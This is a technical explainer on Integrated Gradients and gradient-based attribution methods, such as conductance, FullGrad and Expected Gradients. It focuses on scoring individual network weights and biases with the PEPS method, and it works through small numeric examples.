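# Scoring individual weights and biases by integrating gradients over inputs and parameters

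## What does Integrated Gradients compute, and what would it mean to explain a weight?

Integrated Gradients (IG) is a method for explaining why a neural network gave a particular output. It gives each input, such as each pixel of a photograph, a number called an attribution, which measures how much that input contributed to the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced IG in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and tried it on image classifiers, a translation system and a model that predicts whether a molecule acts on a given biological target. IG is now a standard tool, and researchers still publish variants of it.

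Some researchers have tried to extend the idea behind IG to the weights and biases a network learns in training, so that each weight gets a score as each pixel does. An attribution always compares the actual case with some other case. Choosing that other case is already difficult for pixels, and it is harder for weights.

### Inputs, parameters and gradients

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them, bends the results with a simple nonlinear function, and repeats this layer after layer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write the whole computation for a network of $m$ layers as

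$$F(x) = W^m \phi(W^{m-1} \phi(\dots \phi(W^1 x + b^1) \dots) + b^{m-1}) + b^m$$

Here $x$ is the input, each $W$ is a table of weights, each $b$ is a list of biases, and $\phi$ is the nonlinear function. A common choice for $\phi$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A weight multiplies a signal and a bias adds to it. If $\theta$ is the list of all the weights and biases, which are called the network's parameters, then the network is a function $F(x, \theta)$ of two arguments. We take the output of $F$ to be a single number, such as the score for the label "dog". Training adjusts $\theta$, which then stays the same for every input picture.

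A gradient measures how fast $F$ changes when one of the numbers it depends on changes slightly while the others stay fixed. So $F(x, \theta)$ has one gradient for each input, $\partial F / \partial x_i$, and one for each parameter, $\partial F / \partial \theta_j$. (Strictly, each of these is a partial derivative and the gradient is the list of them all, but it is common in this literature to call each one a gradient.) Standard software computes both kinds in a backward pass through the network. Training adjusts the parameters using the gradients of an error measure with respect to them. Methods that explain single predictions have mostly used gradients with respect to the inputs.

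In a linear model, the output is a sum of coefficients times input values, and practitioners inspect those products to see which input drove a prediction. For a network, the gradient at the actual input is the closest thing to a coefficient, so gradient times input seems like a sensible score to start from.

### Saturation

The trouble is that a gradient describes the function only in the immediate neighbourhood of one point. Sundararajan and colleagues give a minimal case, a network with one input and one ReLU:

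$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

This function is 0 at $x = 0$, rises to 1 at $x = 1$, and stays at 1 after that. Suppose the input is $x = 2$, so the output is 1. Moving the input to 1.9 or 2.1 doesn't change the output, so the gradient is 0, and any score built on that gradient is 0 too. Yet the output depends only on $x$, and it would have been 0 if $x$ were 0.

This is called saturation. The function has levelled off at the point of interest, so the local slope no longer reflects how the output reached its value. Saturation also happens in large networks. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) traces the output of an image classifier, Inception V4, as a picture fades in from a blank image. The score for the correct class rises early and then flattens, and it is barely changing by the time the full picture appears.

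IG avoids this by averaging the gradient along the path from a reference point to the actual input. In the one-variable case, the gradient is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 between 1 and 2, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the output.

### The formula, and why the attributions add up

Call the reference point the baseline and write it $x'$. Let $p(\alpha) = x' + \alpha (x - x')$. As $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, this point moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. For input number $i$, IG is

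$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(p(\alpha)\big) \, d\alpha$$

The integral is the average gradient along that line. The factor in front is this input's displacement from its baseline value.

The displacement factor may look like an afterthought, but the main guarantee of the method rests on it. Let $g(\alpha)$ be the network's output at position $\alpha$ on the line. By the chain rule, the rate at which $g$ changes is the sum, over all inputs, of each input's gradient times the speed at which that input is moving, and on a straight line that speed is just the displacement:

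$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i) \, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(p(\alpha)\big)$$

The fundamental theorem of calculus says that integrating a rate of change gives the total change. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 therefore yields

$$F(x) - F(x') = \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x)$$

Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, meaning that its attributions add up to the difference in output between the actual input and the baseline. This holds for ReLU networks despite their kinks, because the theorem only requires the function to be continuous and to have a gradient almost everywhere.

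When a function has two inputs, Integrated Gradients divides the change in output between them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the example $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$, where the output is 1. With a baseline of $(0, 0)$, the line from the baseline to the input consists of the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, with $\alpha$ going from 0 to 1. The gradient for $x_1$ is the current value of $x_2$, which is $\alpha$, so its average along the line is 1/2. Multiplying this average by the displacement of $x_1$, which is 1, gives $x_1$ a score of 1/2. By the same reasoning $x_2$ gets 1/2, for a total of 1. Gradient times input, which uses only the gradient at the end point, would give each input 1, for a total of 2, twice the output.

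If we move the baseline to $(1, 0)$, the first input no longer changes along the path, so its attribution is 0 and the second input's is 1. The function and the prediction haven't changed, and both sets of attributions correctly sum to the change in output from baseline to input.

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how that sum is divided among the inputs. As Wang and colleagues point out, there are as many unknown scores as inputs and only one prediction to constrain them. Sundararajan and colleagues narrow the possibilities with further requirements, two of which matter later. Implementation invariance requires that two networks computing the same function get the same attributions, even if their parameters differ. Symmetry requires equal scores for two inputs that play interchangeable roles and have equal values. The straight line is the only single path from baseline to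 input that always respects symmetry.

Even so, the choice is partly a matter of taste. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$, IG credits everything to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is smaller all along the line. The Shapley-Shubik method, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over the possible orders, gives each 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result is somewhat subjective. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) caution in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* that nobody derived the straight line from a proof that it gives faithful explanations, and that whether a path does so is an empirical matter.

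In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of the integral, though their translation system needed 100 to 1,000. If the attributions do not add up to roughly the difference in output, as completeness requires, the user needs more points.

### Choosing a baseline

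The product example shows how much depends on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using one by appealing to how people assign blame. Calling something a cause means comparing the outcome with what would have happened without it, and the baseline represents that absence. They suggest a black picture for images and a vector of zeros for text. They also recommend checking that the network's output at the baseline is close to zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the output itself.

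But zero is often a meaningful value. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a medical model that takes a patient's blood sugar as an input. A level of 0 would be fatal, but with a baseline of all zeros, its displacement from the baseline is 0, so it gets an attribution of 0. Black pixels also get an attribution of 0 against a black baseline, even when the object in the picture is black.

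Later work treats this dependence on the baseline as a weakness in practice. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes another variant of IG, points out that different baselines can lead to qualitatively different explanations. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) is more charitable, arguing that an explicit baseline can be an advantage because it makes clear which question the user is asking. On this view, the two answers for $x_1 x_2$ don't conflict, because they answer different questions, and the user has to know which one they meant. The same paper warns about baselines such as an average state that the physical system never takes.

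Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, proposed a way to avoid betting on one reference point. Their method, Expected Gradients, uses the training examples as baselines and averages over them:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)} \left[ (x_i - x'_i) \, \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \right]$$

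The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, taken here over baselines $x'$ from the data distribution $D$ and positions $\alpha$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The displacement is now inside the average because it depends on the baseline. Completeness still holds in an adjusted form, with the attributions adding up to the output at $x$ minus the average output over the baselines. If $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$ are equally likely baselines for the product example, the attributions are the averages of the two earlier answers, 1/4 for $x_1$ and 3/4 for $x_2$, and they still sum to 1.

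Averages like this usually take too much computation to evaluate exactly. Monte Carlo estimation instead draws points at random, evaluates the expression in the brackets at each, and takes the mean. The estimate is correct on average for any number of draws, and its typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of that number.

For Expected Gradients, one draw consists of a random training example and a random position on the line from it to the input. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) note in *Causal Integrated Gradients* that even a single draw gives an unbiased, though noisy, estimate. Erion and colleagues use this when they build attributions into training, where they find that one draw per example can be enough because the noise averages out over many training steps.

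They also compared the methods on synthetic data with correlated inputs, using 18 benchmark measures of how well an attribution method finds the inputs that matter most to a model. Expected Gradients beat IG on 17 of them, mostly by a few per cent. This is a consistent but small advantage on artificial data, and it does not solve the baseline problem. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* raises the worry that the user must now choose a distribution instead of a point. But the training data is easier to defend than a black image, because the input is then compared with cases the network learned from.

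### From inputs to weights

Everything so far explains inputs. In *Explaining Model Parameters Using the Product Space*, Payne, Patrick and Fernandez distinguish between explaining inputs, intermediate features and parameters.

Intermediate features are the numbers that pass between layers while the network processes an input. In an image classifier they form feature maps, grids that record where in the picture a pattern appears. They may look nothing like the picture, but they are computed from it and change when it does, so a baseline picture produces baseline features. Payne and colleagues therefore consider the methods for inputs good enough for intermediate features as well.

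They argue that parameters are a different class of object from inputs and need their own method. A dataset contains thousands of pictures in which a pixel takes different values, but a trained weight has the same value for all of them, so the dataset provides no alternative values to compare it with.

One could use zero as the baseline and treat it as the weight's absence, since a weight of zero passes no signal. But training tuned all the other weights to work with this one at its trained value, and the network with this weight set to zero may be far from any that occurred during training. Other possible baselines are the weight's value before training and values close to its trained value.

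The choice of baseline matters even in a network with a single connection, $F(x, \theta) = \theta x$. Suppose the trained weight is 2 and the input is 3, so the output is 6. The IG formula, applied to the weight, attributes all 6 units of output to it when the baseline is 0, but only 0.3 when the baseline is 1.9.

A weight's contribution also depends on the input. At $x = 0$ the weight contributes nothing, whatever the baseline. At $x = -3$, with a baseline of 0, it contributes $-6$, and averaging that with the contribution at $x = 3$ gives the network's only weight a score of 0. A pixel's attribution applies to one picture, but someone who asks how important a weight is usually wants an answer for the whole network, so they have to decide which inputs to include and how to combine them.

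Payne and colleagues make both choices by averaging a parameter's gradient over a set of inputs and a set of nearby parameter values at once. They call this method Parameter Explanations using the Product Space (PEPS). The score is relative to other values the parameter could have had. But the network runs with only the trained value, and it is not obvious that gradients at other values explain what the trained weight does.

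## Do scores for neurons already explain the weights?

Before Payne and colleagues proposed PEPS, other researchers had extended gradient attribution from a network's inputs to its neurons. Each neuron in a layer combines the signals it receives into a single number, its activation, and passes it to the next layer. If a neuron's score also explained the weights that feed it, there would be little need for a separate method to score weights.

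### Conductance

In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) built on IG. A pixel can affect the output only through the neurons in each hidden layer, so they measured how much of the pixel's attribution flows through each neuron.

IG needs the gradient of the output with respect to input $x_i$. If $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the neurons of one hidden layer, the chain rule splits that gradient into one term per neuron:

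$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j} \, \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}$$

Each term is the neuron's effect on the output times the input's effect on the neuron. Putting a single neuron's term into the IG formula, and then summing over all the inputs, gives that neuron's conductance:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{y}(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y} \, \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

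Conductance uses gradients along the same straight line as IG. By the chain rule, the conductances of all the neurons in a layer add up to the total IG attribution, so completeness holds for each hidden layer separately.

Conductance also works when the output saturates. Take a neuron $y = 2x$ that feeds an output $z = \min(y, 1)$, with $x = 1$ and a baseline of 0. (The paper prints max instead of min, but its numbers only fit min.) At $x = 1$ the output has levelled off, so its gradient with respect to $y$ is 0. But that gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from the baseline, where $y$ grows from 0 to 1, so the conductance is 1, the whole change in output.

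Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on Inception, an image classifier. They scored each filter (a small set of weights that the network reuses at every position in the image) by summing the conductances of its neurons. Then they switched filters off one at a time and measured the drop in the predicted label's score. Over 100 images, conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with that drop. The correlation was 0.92 for activation times gradient, but they consider this partly an artefact, because removing one filter at a time is close to measuring a gradient. When they switched off the filters with the highest conductance, the predicted label changed after an average of 3.7 of the network's 5,484 filters. This is decent evidence that filters with high conductance matter to a prediction.

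### The same number, computed more cheaply

The formula calls for the gradient of every neuron with respect to every input. Dhamdhere and colleagues limited their test to 100 images because their implementation scaled badly. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a way around this by moving the sum over inputs inside the integral. By the chain rule, the sum of $(x_i - x'_i)\, \partial y / \partial x_i$ is simply the rate at which the neuron's activation changes as the input moves along the path. So

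$$\mathrm{Cond}^{y}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y} \, \frac{dy}{d\alpha} \, d\alpha$$

This is a path integral like IG, but over the hidden layer's activations instead of the input. The input still moves in a straight line, but the activations usually follow a bent path because the layers below are nonlinear. The method runs the network at $n$ points along the line. For each neuron, it multiplies the output's gradient with respect to that neuron at each point by the change in the neuron's activation since the previous point, then sums the products. Shrikumar and colleagues call this Neuron Integrated Gradients.

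Shrikumar and colleagues tested Neuron Integrated Gradients on a classifier of handwritten digits. They reset a tenth of a layer's neurons to their baseline activations and checked how well the scores predicted the change in output. In the second convolutional layer, the mean error was about 256. DeepLIFT, an older method that passes differences from a baseline through the network by fixed rules, had an error of 146 and ran in about 15 seconds, against 564 for Neuron Integrated Gradients with ten steps. The integral was also no more accurate than the gradient at the actual input multiplied by the change in activation, which had an error of 255. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalising from this, since the simpler calculation fails when the network saturates.

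### Averaging over a chosen set of inputs

Another neuron score dispensed with the fixed path. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, cut the network in two at a chosen layer. The lower part $h$ turns the input into activations $z = h(x)$, and the upper part $g$ turns those into the output. The internal influence of neuron $j$ is

$$\chi_j = \int \frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\bigg|_{h(x)} P(x) \, dx$$

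This score is the average gradient of the output with respect to the neuron, over inputs drawn from a distribution $P$ that the user picks. If $P$ contains only one picture, the score is the ordinary gradient. If $P$ covers all pictures of cats, the score describes what the network uses to recognise cats in general. A uniform distribution along the line from a baseline to a picture gives something close to IG.

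The user also chooses which output to explain. When Leino and colleagues used the score for "sports car" minus the score for "convertible", the most influential group of neurons in one layer mostly responded to the car's roof. In another test, they kept only the most influential neurons for a class in a layer of 4,096 neurons. With less than a quarter of the layer left, the network recognised 71 per cent of chainsaws, up from 14 per cent with the layer intact.

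Internal influence has no displacement factor, so the scores don't add up to any particular total. Dhamdhere and colleagues object that they can also have the wrong sign. Suppose a neuron computes $y = -x$ and the network's output is $y$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to $-1$. The neuron's conductance is $-1$, but its internal influence is $+1$, because raising $y$ would raise the output. The problem also appeared in a real network that classifies the sentiment of reviews, where the correlation between a filter's score and the effect of removing it was 0.88 for conductance and $-0.43$ for internal influence.

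Leino and colleagues reply that influence is different from attribution. Influence measures how sensitive the output is to a neuron, and they see no reason why sensitivities should sum to the output. They also want the score to depend only on inputs the network might really receive, since its behaviour on other inputs is unpredictable, and a path from a black picture may include such inputs. This is a fair defence of the definition, but conductance did much better at predicting what happens when a neuron is removed.

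### What a neuron's score leaves out

Payne and colleagues object that conductance and Neuron Integrated Gradients produce "aggregated feature attributions". In their view, these methods apply IG to the signals entering a parameter, add up the results and assign the total to the parameter. The total applies only to inputs on one path, and the weights stay at their trained values throughout.

Their wording blurs a distinction, because they use "neuron" and "parameter" almost interchangeably, while the earlier papers only claimed to score neurons. The complaint about the path also doesn't touch internal influence, which can average over any set of inputs. But all three methods do hold the weights fixed, and a very small network is enough to show what pooling loses:

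$$F = v \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2)$$

Let $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, $v = 2$ and $x = (3, 0)$. The hidden neuron's activation is 3 and the output is 6. From a baseline of $(0, 0)$, the activation rises by 3 while the output's gradient with respect to it stays at 2, so the neuron's conductance is 6.

The neuron's score of 6 is correct, but it doesn't distinguish $w_1$ from $w_2$. The weight $w_2$ multiplies zero, so changing it from 1 to 50 affects neither the output nor the neuron's score. The gradients with respect to the weights do distinguish them, since the gradient is $v x_1 = 6$ for $w_1$ and $v x_2 = 0$ for $w_2$.

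Pooling can also hide weights that work against each other. Let $w_2 = -1$ and $x = (3, 2)$. The activation is now 1, and both the output and the neuron's conductance are 2. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives 6 for $w_1$ and $-4$ for $w_2$, which sum to 2. The outgoing weight $v$ also gets 2 by this measure. *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (2020) proves that this match holds for any hidden neuron in a ReLU network. Gradient times weight, summed over the parameters entering the neuron (including its bias), equals the same sum over the weights leaving it. Many different sets of incoming weights can produce the same total.

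We could split a neuron's score further, among its incoming weights. In the first example, conductance before the sum over inputs is 6 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Each input enters through one weight, so we could assign these values to $w_1$ and $w_2$. In a deeper network, we could do the same with the signals arriving from the previous layer. Payne and colleagues are therefore right that earlier methods, as published, could not give each weight its own value, but the idea behind those methods could be extended to do so.

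Such a split would still describe changing signals passing through fixed weights. It would also give every bias a score of 0, because a bias doesn't change as the input moves along the path.

### Biases can have exact scores

For biases there was already a better answer. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, noticed that even a linear model with $D$ inputs has $D + 1$ parameters, so a list of $D$ input scores cannot capture everything the model does. Their method, FullGrad, gives the biases scores of their own. For a ReLU network with biases $b$, they prove that

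$$F(x; b) = \sum_i x_i \, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} + \sum_k b_k \, \frac{\partial F}{\partial b_k}$$

The proof relies on how the output scales with the input. In a ReLU network without biases, making the input 1 per cent larger makes every signal, and so the output, 1 per cent larger. The gradient gives the rate of this growth, so multiplying each input by its gradient and summing over the inputs gives exactly the output. With biases, the same holds if we scale the inputs and biases together.

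We can check this on a network with one hidden neuron:

$$F = v \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(w x + b)$$

With $x = 3$, $w = 1$, $b = -1$ and $v = 2$, the activation is 2 and the output is 4. The gradient with respect to $x$ is $v w = 2$, so the input's term is 6. The gradient with respect to $b$ is $v = 2$, so the bias's term is $-2$. The two terms add up to the output, $6 - 2 = 4$.

FullGrad does attribute the output to individual parameters, and it needs no integral or explicit baseline. As Sarpong and Commey point out, its terms sum to the output itself, whereas IG's sum to a difference from a baseline. For example, for the saturated function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, IG with a baseline of 0 credits the whole output of 1 to $x$, while FullGrad credits it all to the constant 1 at the front. Srinivas and Fleuret prefer FullGrad's attribution because it doesn't depend on a baseline, but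 it doesn't help explain why the output is 1 rather than 0, its value at $x = 0$.

An exact split also doesn't show what would happen if a bias were zero. If we change the input in the one-neuron example to $x = 0.5$, the sum $wx + b$ becomes $-0.5$, so the ReLU outputs 0 and both terms are 0. The bias gets a score of 0 even though it is the only thing keeping the neuron off, since without it the output would be 1.

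The "biases" in the formula include some constants that aren't trained biases. Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which adds such constants when it rescales signals using running averages. Srinivas and Fleuret found that these constants are often much larger than the trained biases. The heat maps they draw from the scores are only approximate, because the maps use rescaled absolute values and leave out the biases of fully connected layers.

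The formula also fails for Transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Transformers multiply signals by one another, and the gradient terms then count the same output twice, as gradient times input did for $x_1 x_2$. In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) measured an average gap of 11.0 between the output and the sum of the terms across seven vision models. They brought the gap to zero by changing the backward pass, for instance by treating some multipliers as constants, so the corrected scores no longer use the network's true gradients.

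How much the biases matter depends on what one measures. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which the bias part of a network's output alone correctly classified over 30 per cent of test images in a dataset with 100 classes. That part still depends on the weights and the input, however, because they determine which ReLUs are on and how much each bias affects the output. The biases add little to locating important pixels. When Mehri and colleagues dropped them from their corrected method, its score on one test fell from 74.1 to 73.9.

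If the formula also included a term for each weight, the scores would no longer sum to the output. In the one-neuron example, gradient times weight is 6 for $w$ and 4 for $v$. Adding these to the 6 for $x$ and the $-2$ for $b$ gives 14, but the output is 4. The same 6 would be counted twice, once for $x$ and once for $w$.

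## How does averaging over inputs and parameters together score one weight?

Conductance, internal influence and FullGrad all keep the weights at their trained values, but PEPS varies them along with the inputs. It extends a framework that PEPS's three creators had developed for pixels.

### A general form for averaged gradients

IG averages gradients along one line, and Expected Gradients averages them along many. Payne, Patrick and Fernandez, in *Visualizing and Generalizing Integrated Attributions*, allow any region of input space instead. They define a Generalized Integrated Attribution of a network $F$ as

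$$\int_S A(F, x)\, p_S(x)\, dx$$

The set $S$ contains the points to average over, the density $p_S$ determines how much each point counts, and the statistic $A$ is whatever the user wants to compute at each point.

If $A$ is the gradient, the formula gives the average gradient over $S$. The main example in the paper takes $S$ to be a ball around an input $x_0$, with every point in it counting equally:

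$$\frac{1}{V_n(\rho)} \int_{B_\rho(x_0)} \nabla F(x)\, dx$$

Here $n$ is the number of input values, $V_n(\rho)$ is the volume of the ball, and $\rho$ is its radius, which Payne and colleagues call the locality radius. As the radius grows, the average expands from near copies of the picture to include points that look nothing like it.

Payne and colleagues present Expected Gradients, and therefore IG, as special cases of the average gradient. This is true only if $A$ also includes the displacement from the baseline, which the plain average gradient leaves out.

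They also don't sample the ball evenly in practice. For each picture, they draw lines to 100 reference images and pick five random points on each line within the ball, 500 in total. These points cluster near the centre, whereas most of a ball's volume is near its surface. So they compute an average over $S$ with a different density from the one in the formula.

The ball average did no better than IG at scoring pixels. Payne and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On faithfulness correlation, which checks whether removing higher-scoring pixels changes the output more, the ball average got 0.022 with a radius of 1 and 0.018 with a radius of 1,000, while IG got 0.048. The ball average's scores also changed much more than IG's when the picture changed slightly, though some of that is probably noise from using only 100 sample points. All three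 correlations are tiny, and a result for pixels may not carry over to weights.

Payne and colleagues call the average gradient "generalized integrated gradients", but Merrill, Ward and colleagues had already used that name for a different method in *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (2019). The 2019 method is for lenders who combine neural networks with decision trees. A tree's output is constant except where it jumps, so IG cannot be applied to it directly. The method extends IG to these combined models and gives credit only to input variables, such as those in a loan application, and not to weights.

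### Adding the parameters

PEPS applies the same averaging to pairs. Each pair $(x, \theta)$ consists of one input and one setting of the parameters, and the set of all such pairs is the product space in the method's name. With a set of inputs $S_x$ and a set of parameter settings $S_\theta$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{|S_x|\,|S_\theta|} \int_{S_x} \int_{S_\theta} \nabla_\theta F(x, \theta)\, d\theta\, dx$$

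This is a list with one number per parameter, each the average of that parameter's gradient over all the pairs. Payne and colleagues call it "Integrated Gradients", but "mean gradient" describes it better and avoids confusion with IG. As in the framework for pixels, the user can replace the gradient with another statistic, which gives three further PEPS measures. Payne's dissertation, *Leveraging Latent Fields for Accurately Attributing Model Behavior*, presents the versions for inputs and for parameters as a single contribution.

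In the experiments, $S_x$ is the training set and $S_\theta$ is a ball around the trained parameters. The training set is finite, so the outer integral is really an ordinary mean over pictures. Both sets are too large to cover completely, and the method samples from them:

1. Choose the output $F$ to explain and a locality radius $\rho$.
2. Draw some inputs at random from the training set.
3. Draw some parameter settings at random from the ball of radius $\rho$ around the trained parameters.
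4. For each pair of a sampled input and a sampled setting, run the network with those parameters on that input, and use a backward pass to compute the gradient of $F$ with respect to each parameter.
5. For each parameter, average its gradients over all the pairs.

The method uses the sampled settings only to compute gradients. It doesn't train the network, and it restores the trained parameters afterwards.

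For their pruning experiments, Payne and colleagues pair each of 32 inputs with each of 32 parameter settings, which gives 1,024 gradients for every parameter. This takes 1,024 backward passes in total, because each pass yields the gradients for all the parameters at once. The average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average output, so a program computing only the mean gradient can process the 32 inputs as one batch and run just 32 backward passes, one for each setting. The other measures need the individual gradients.

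However, 1,024 gradients from such a grid are less informative than gradients from 1,024 independent pairs, because they involve only 32 different pictures. Payne and colleagues also score a network trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and 32 pictures can cover at most 32 of them. A weight that matters only for recognising some other class could easily get a low score, and sampling more parameter settings wouldn't help.

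The error of a Monte Carlo average depends on how much the gradients vary and on the number of draws, not directly on the volume of the region. A larger radius increases the error only to the extent that it makes the gradients vary more. In their paper on pixels, Payne and colleagues warn that the number of sample points needed grows exponentially as the radius increases, which is too pessimistic for random sampling.

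### Nine gradients for one weight

Payne and colleagues illustrate the product space with three values of one weight and three inputs. The one-neuron network used earlier is small enough to carry out such a calculation in full:

$$F = v \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(w x + b)$$

Let $b = -1$ and $v = 2$, and let the trained value of $w$ be 1. The three inputs are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and $w$ takes the values 0.5, 1 and 1.5 while $b$ and $v$ stay fixed. The neuron is on when $wx$ is greater than 1. The gradient of $F$ with respect to $w$ is $vx$, or $2x$, when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off.

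| Input | $w = 0.5$ | $w = 1$ (trained) | $w = 1.5$ | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0.5$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x = 1.5$ | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| $x = 3$ | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Mean | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.67 |

The nine gradients sum to 24, so the score of $w$ is 24/9, or about 2.67. If we average over the inputs but keep $w$ at its trained value, we get 3. The difference comes from the pair $w = 0.5$ and $x = 1.5$, where $wx + b$ is $-0.25$. The neuron is off there, so the gradient is 0 instead of 3.

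In the trained network, the average output rises at a rate of 3 as $w$ increases slightly. The score of 2.67 is not a better estimate of that rate, because it averages over three networks, only one of which is the trained network. But the score also reflects a dependence that the gradient at $w = 1$ misses, since the input 1.5 switches the neuron on only when $w$ is large enough.

Three values of $w$ are a coarse sample. If $w$ takes every value between 0.5 and 1.5 equally often, the neuron is on for the input 1.5 whenever $w$ is above 2/3, and the score is 2.83. The average output rises by the same amount as $w$ goes from 0.5 to 1.5.

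The score also depends on the radius. As long as $w$ moves by less than 1/3, no neuron switches on or off for any of the three inputs, so the score is exactly 3 and the parameter average adds nothing to the ordinary gradient. With a radius of 10, where $w$ ranges from $-9$ to 11, the score falls to 1.73, and it approaches 1.67 as the radius grows further. At a very large radius, the neuron is on for all three inputs over about half of the range and off for all of them over the other half, so the trained value of $w$ has almost no effect on the score. If training had ended at $w = 5$ instead, the score would be practically the same.

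### An output or an error?

In the example, $F$ is a single number. An image classifier with ten classes has ten output scores, so computing a gradient requires choosing one score or combining them. $F$ could be the score for the correct class, the score for the predicted class, or the loss, which is the error measure that training is meant to reduce. Payne and colleagues don't state which they use. They also describe the gradients at one point as those of the parameter with respect to the input, but the method needs the gradient of $F$ with respect to the parameter.

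Their experiments on single classes also don't show whether they use the loss or the score for the correct class. To find the weights that matter for one class, they restrict $S_x$ to pictures of that class, which they could do with either.

The choice makes a big difference to the scores. Suppose the three inputs in the example are the training data, and the network with $w = 1$ fits them perfectly, so the targets are its own outputs of 0, 1 and 4. A common loss is half the squared error, whose gradient with respect to $w$ is the error times the gradient of the output. At $w = 1$ every error is 0, so every loss gradient is also 0, even though the output's gradients are 0, 3 and 6.

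The loss gradients on either side of $w = 1$ largely cancel. For the input 3, the gradient is $-18$ at $w = 0.5$, where the output is too low, and $+18$ at $w = 1.5$, where it is too high. The input 1.5 contributes 4.5 at $w = 1.5$ and nothing at $w = 0.5$, where the neuron is off. The other pairs contribute 0. The mean of the nine loss gradients is therefore 0.5, compared with 2.67 for the output gradients. The network would fit the data badly without this weight, but the weight's score is close to zero because the loss rises on both sides of $w = 1$.

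The same thing happens in a large network. Training moves the parameters toward a point where the loss gradient, averaged over the training set, is close to zero for every parameter. PEPS averages over the same training set, so if $F$ is the loss and the radius is small, the true mean gradient of every weight should be near zero in a well-trained network. The scores would then mostly reflect which 32 pictures were drawn and how far short of a minimum training had stopped. The gradient of the correct-class score has no such tendency, because training doesn't move the parameters toward a point where that score stops changing.

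### Moving one weight or all of them

In the worked example, only $w$ varies. The definition also allows $b$ and $v$ to vary at the same time, which changes the score of $w$. Suppose $w$ stays at 1 and $b$ takes the values $-2$, $-1$ and 0. The gradients for $w$ then sum to 25, compared with 27 if $b$ stayed at $-1$, and the score drops from 3 to 2.78. So when all the parameters vary together, a weight's score partly reflects the effect of changing the other parameters.

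Payne and colleagues describe $S_\theta$ as a ball "centered at a parameter", which suggests that they move one weight at a time. They also mention treating a filter or the whole model as a single entity as an alternative that may need extra care in sampling, so they presumably don't normally do that. But the amount of computation required suggests that they move all the parameters together. ResNet-18, the network in their CIFAR-10 experiments, has about 11 million parameters. Moving each one separately would require 1,024 gradients per parameter, or about 11 billion for a single set of scores. If all the parameters move together, the same 1,024 gradients can be used to score all of them.

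They may also have drawn a separate random value for each parameter, within its own interval, and changed them all at once. This would fit the wording and the amount of computation, but the region would be a cube, not a ball. Reproducing the scores would require checking the paper's linked code for both the sampling method and the choice of $F$.

How far a given radius moves each weight depends on the answer. In $n$ dimensions, the distance from the centre is the square root of the sum of the $n$ squared movements, so many tiny movements add up to a large distance. For a point drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $\rho$, the typical movement of one coordinate (the root of its average square) is

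$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{n+2}}$$

In their study of how the scores are distributed, Payne and colleagues use radii of 1 and 10,000. The typical movement of a weight would then be as follows:

| What moves together | Number of parameters | Radius 1 | Radius 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight | 1 | 0.58 | 5,800 |
| One 3-by-3 filter over 512 channels | 4,608 | 0.015 | 147 |
| All of ResNet-18 | about 11 million | 0.0003 | 3 |

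A weight that moves alone can shift by the whole radius, up to 10,000, but it typically shifts by only 3 when all 11 million parameters move together within a ball of the same radius.

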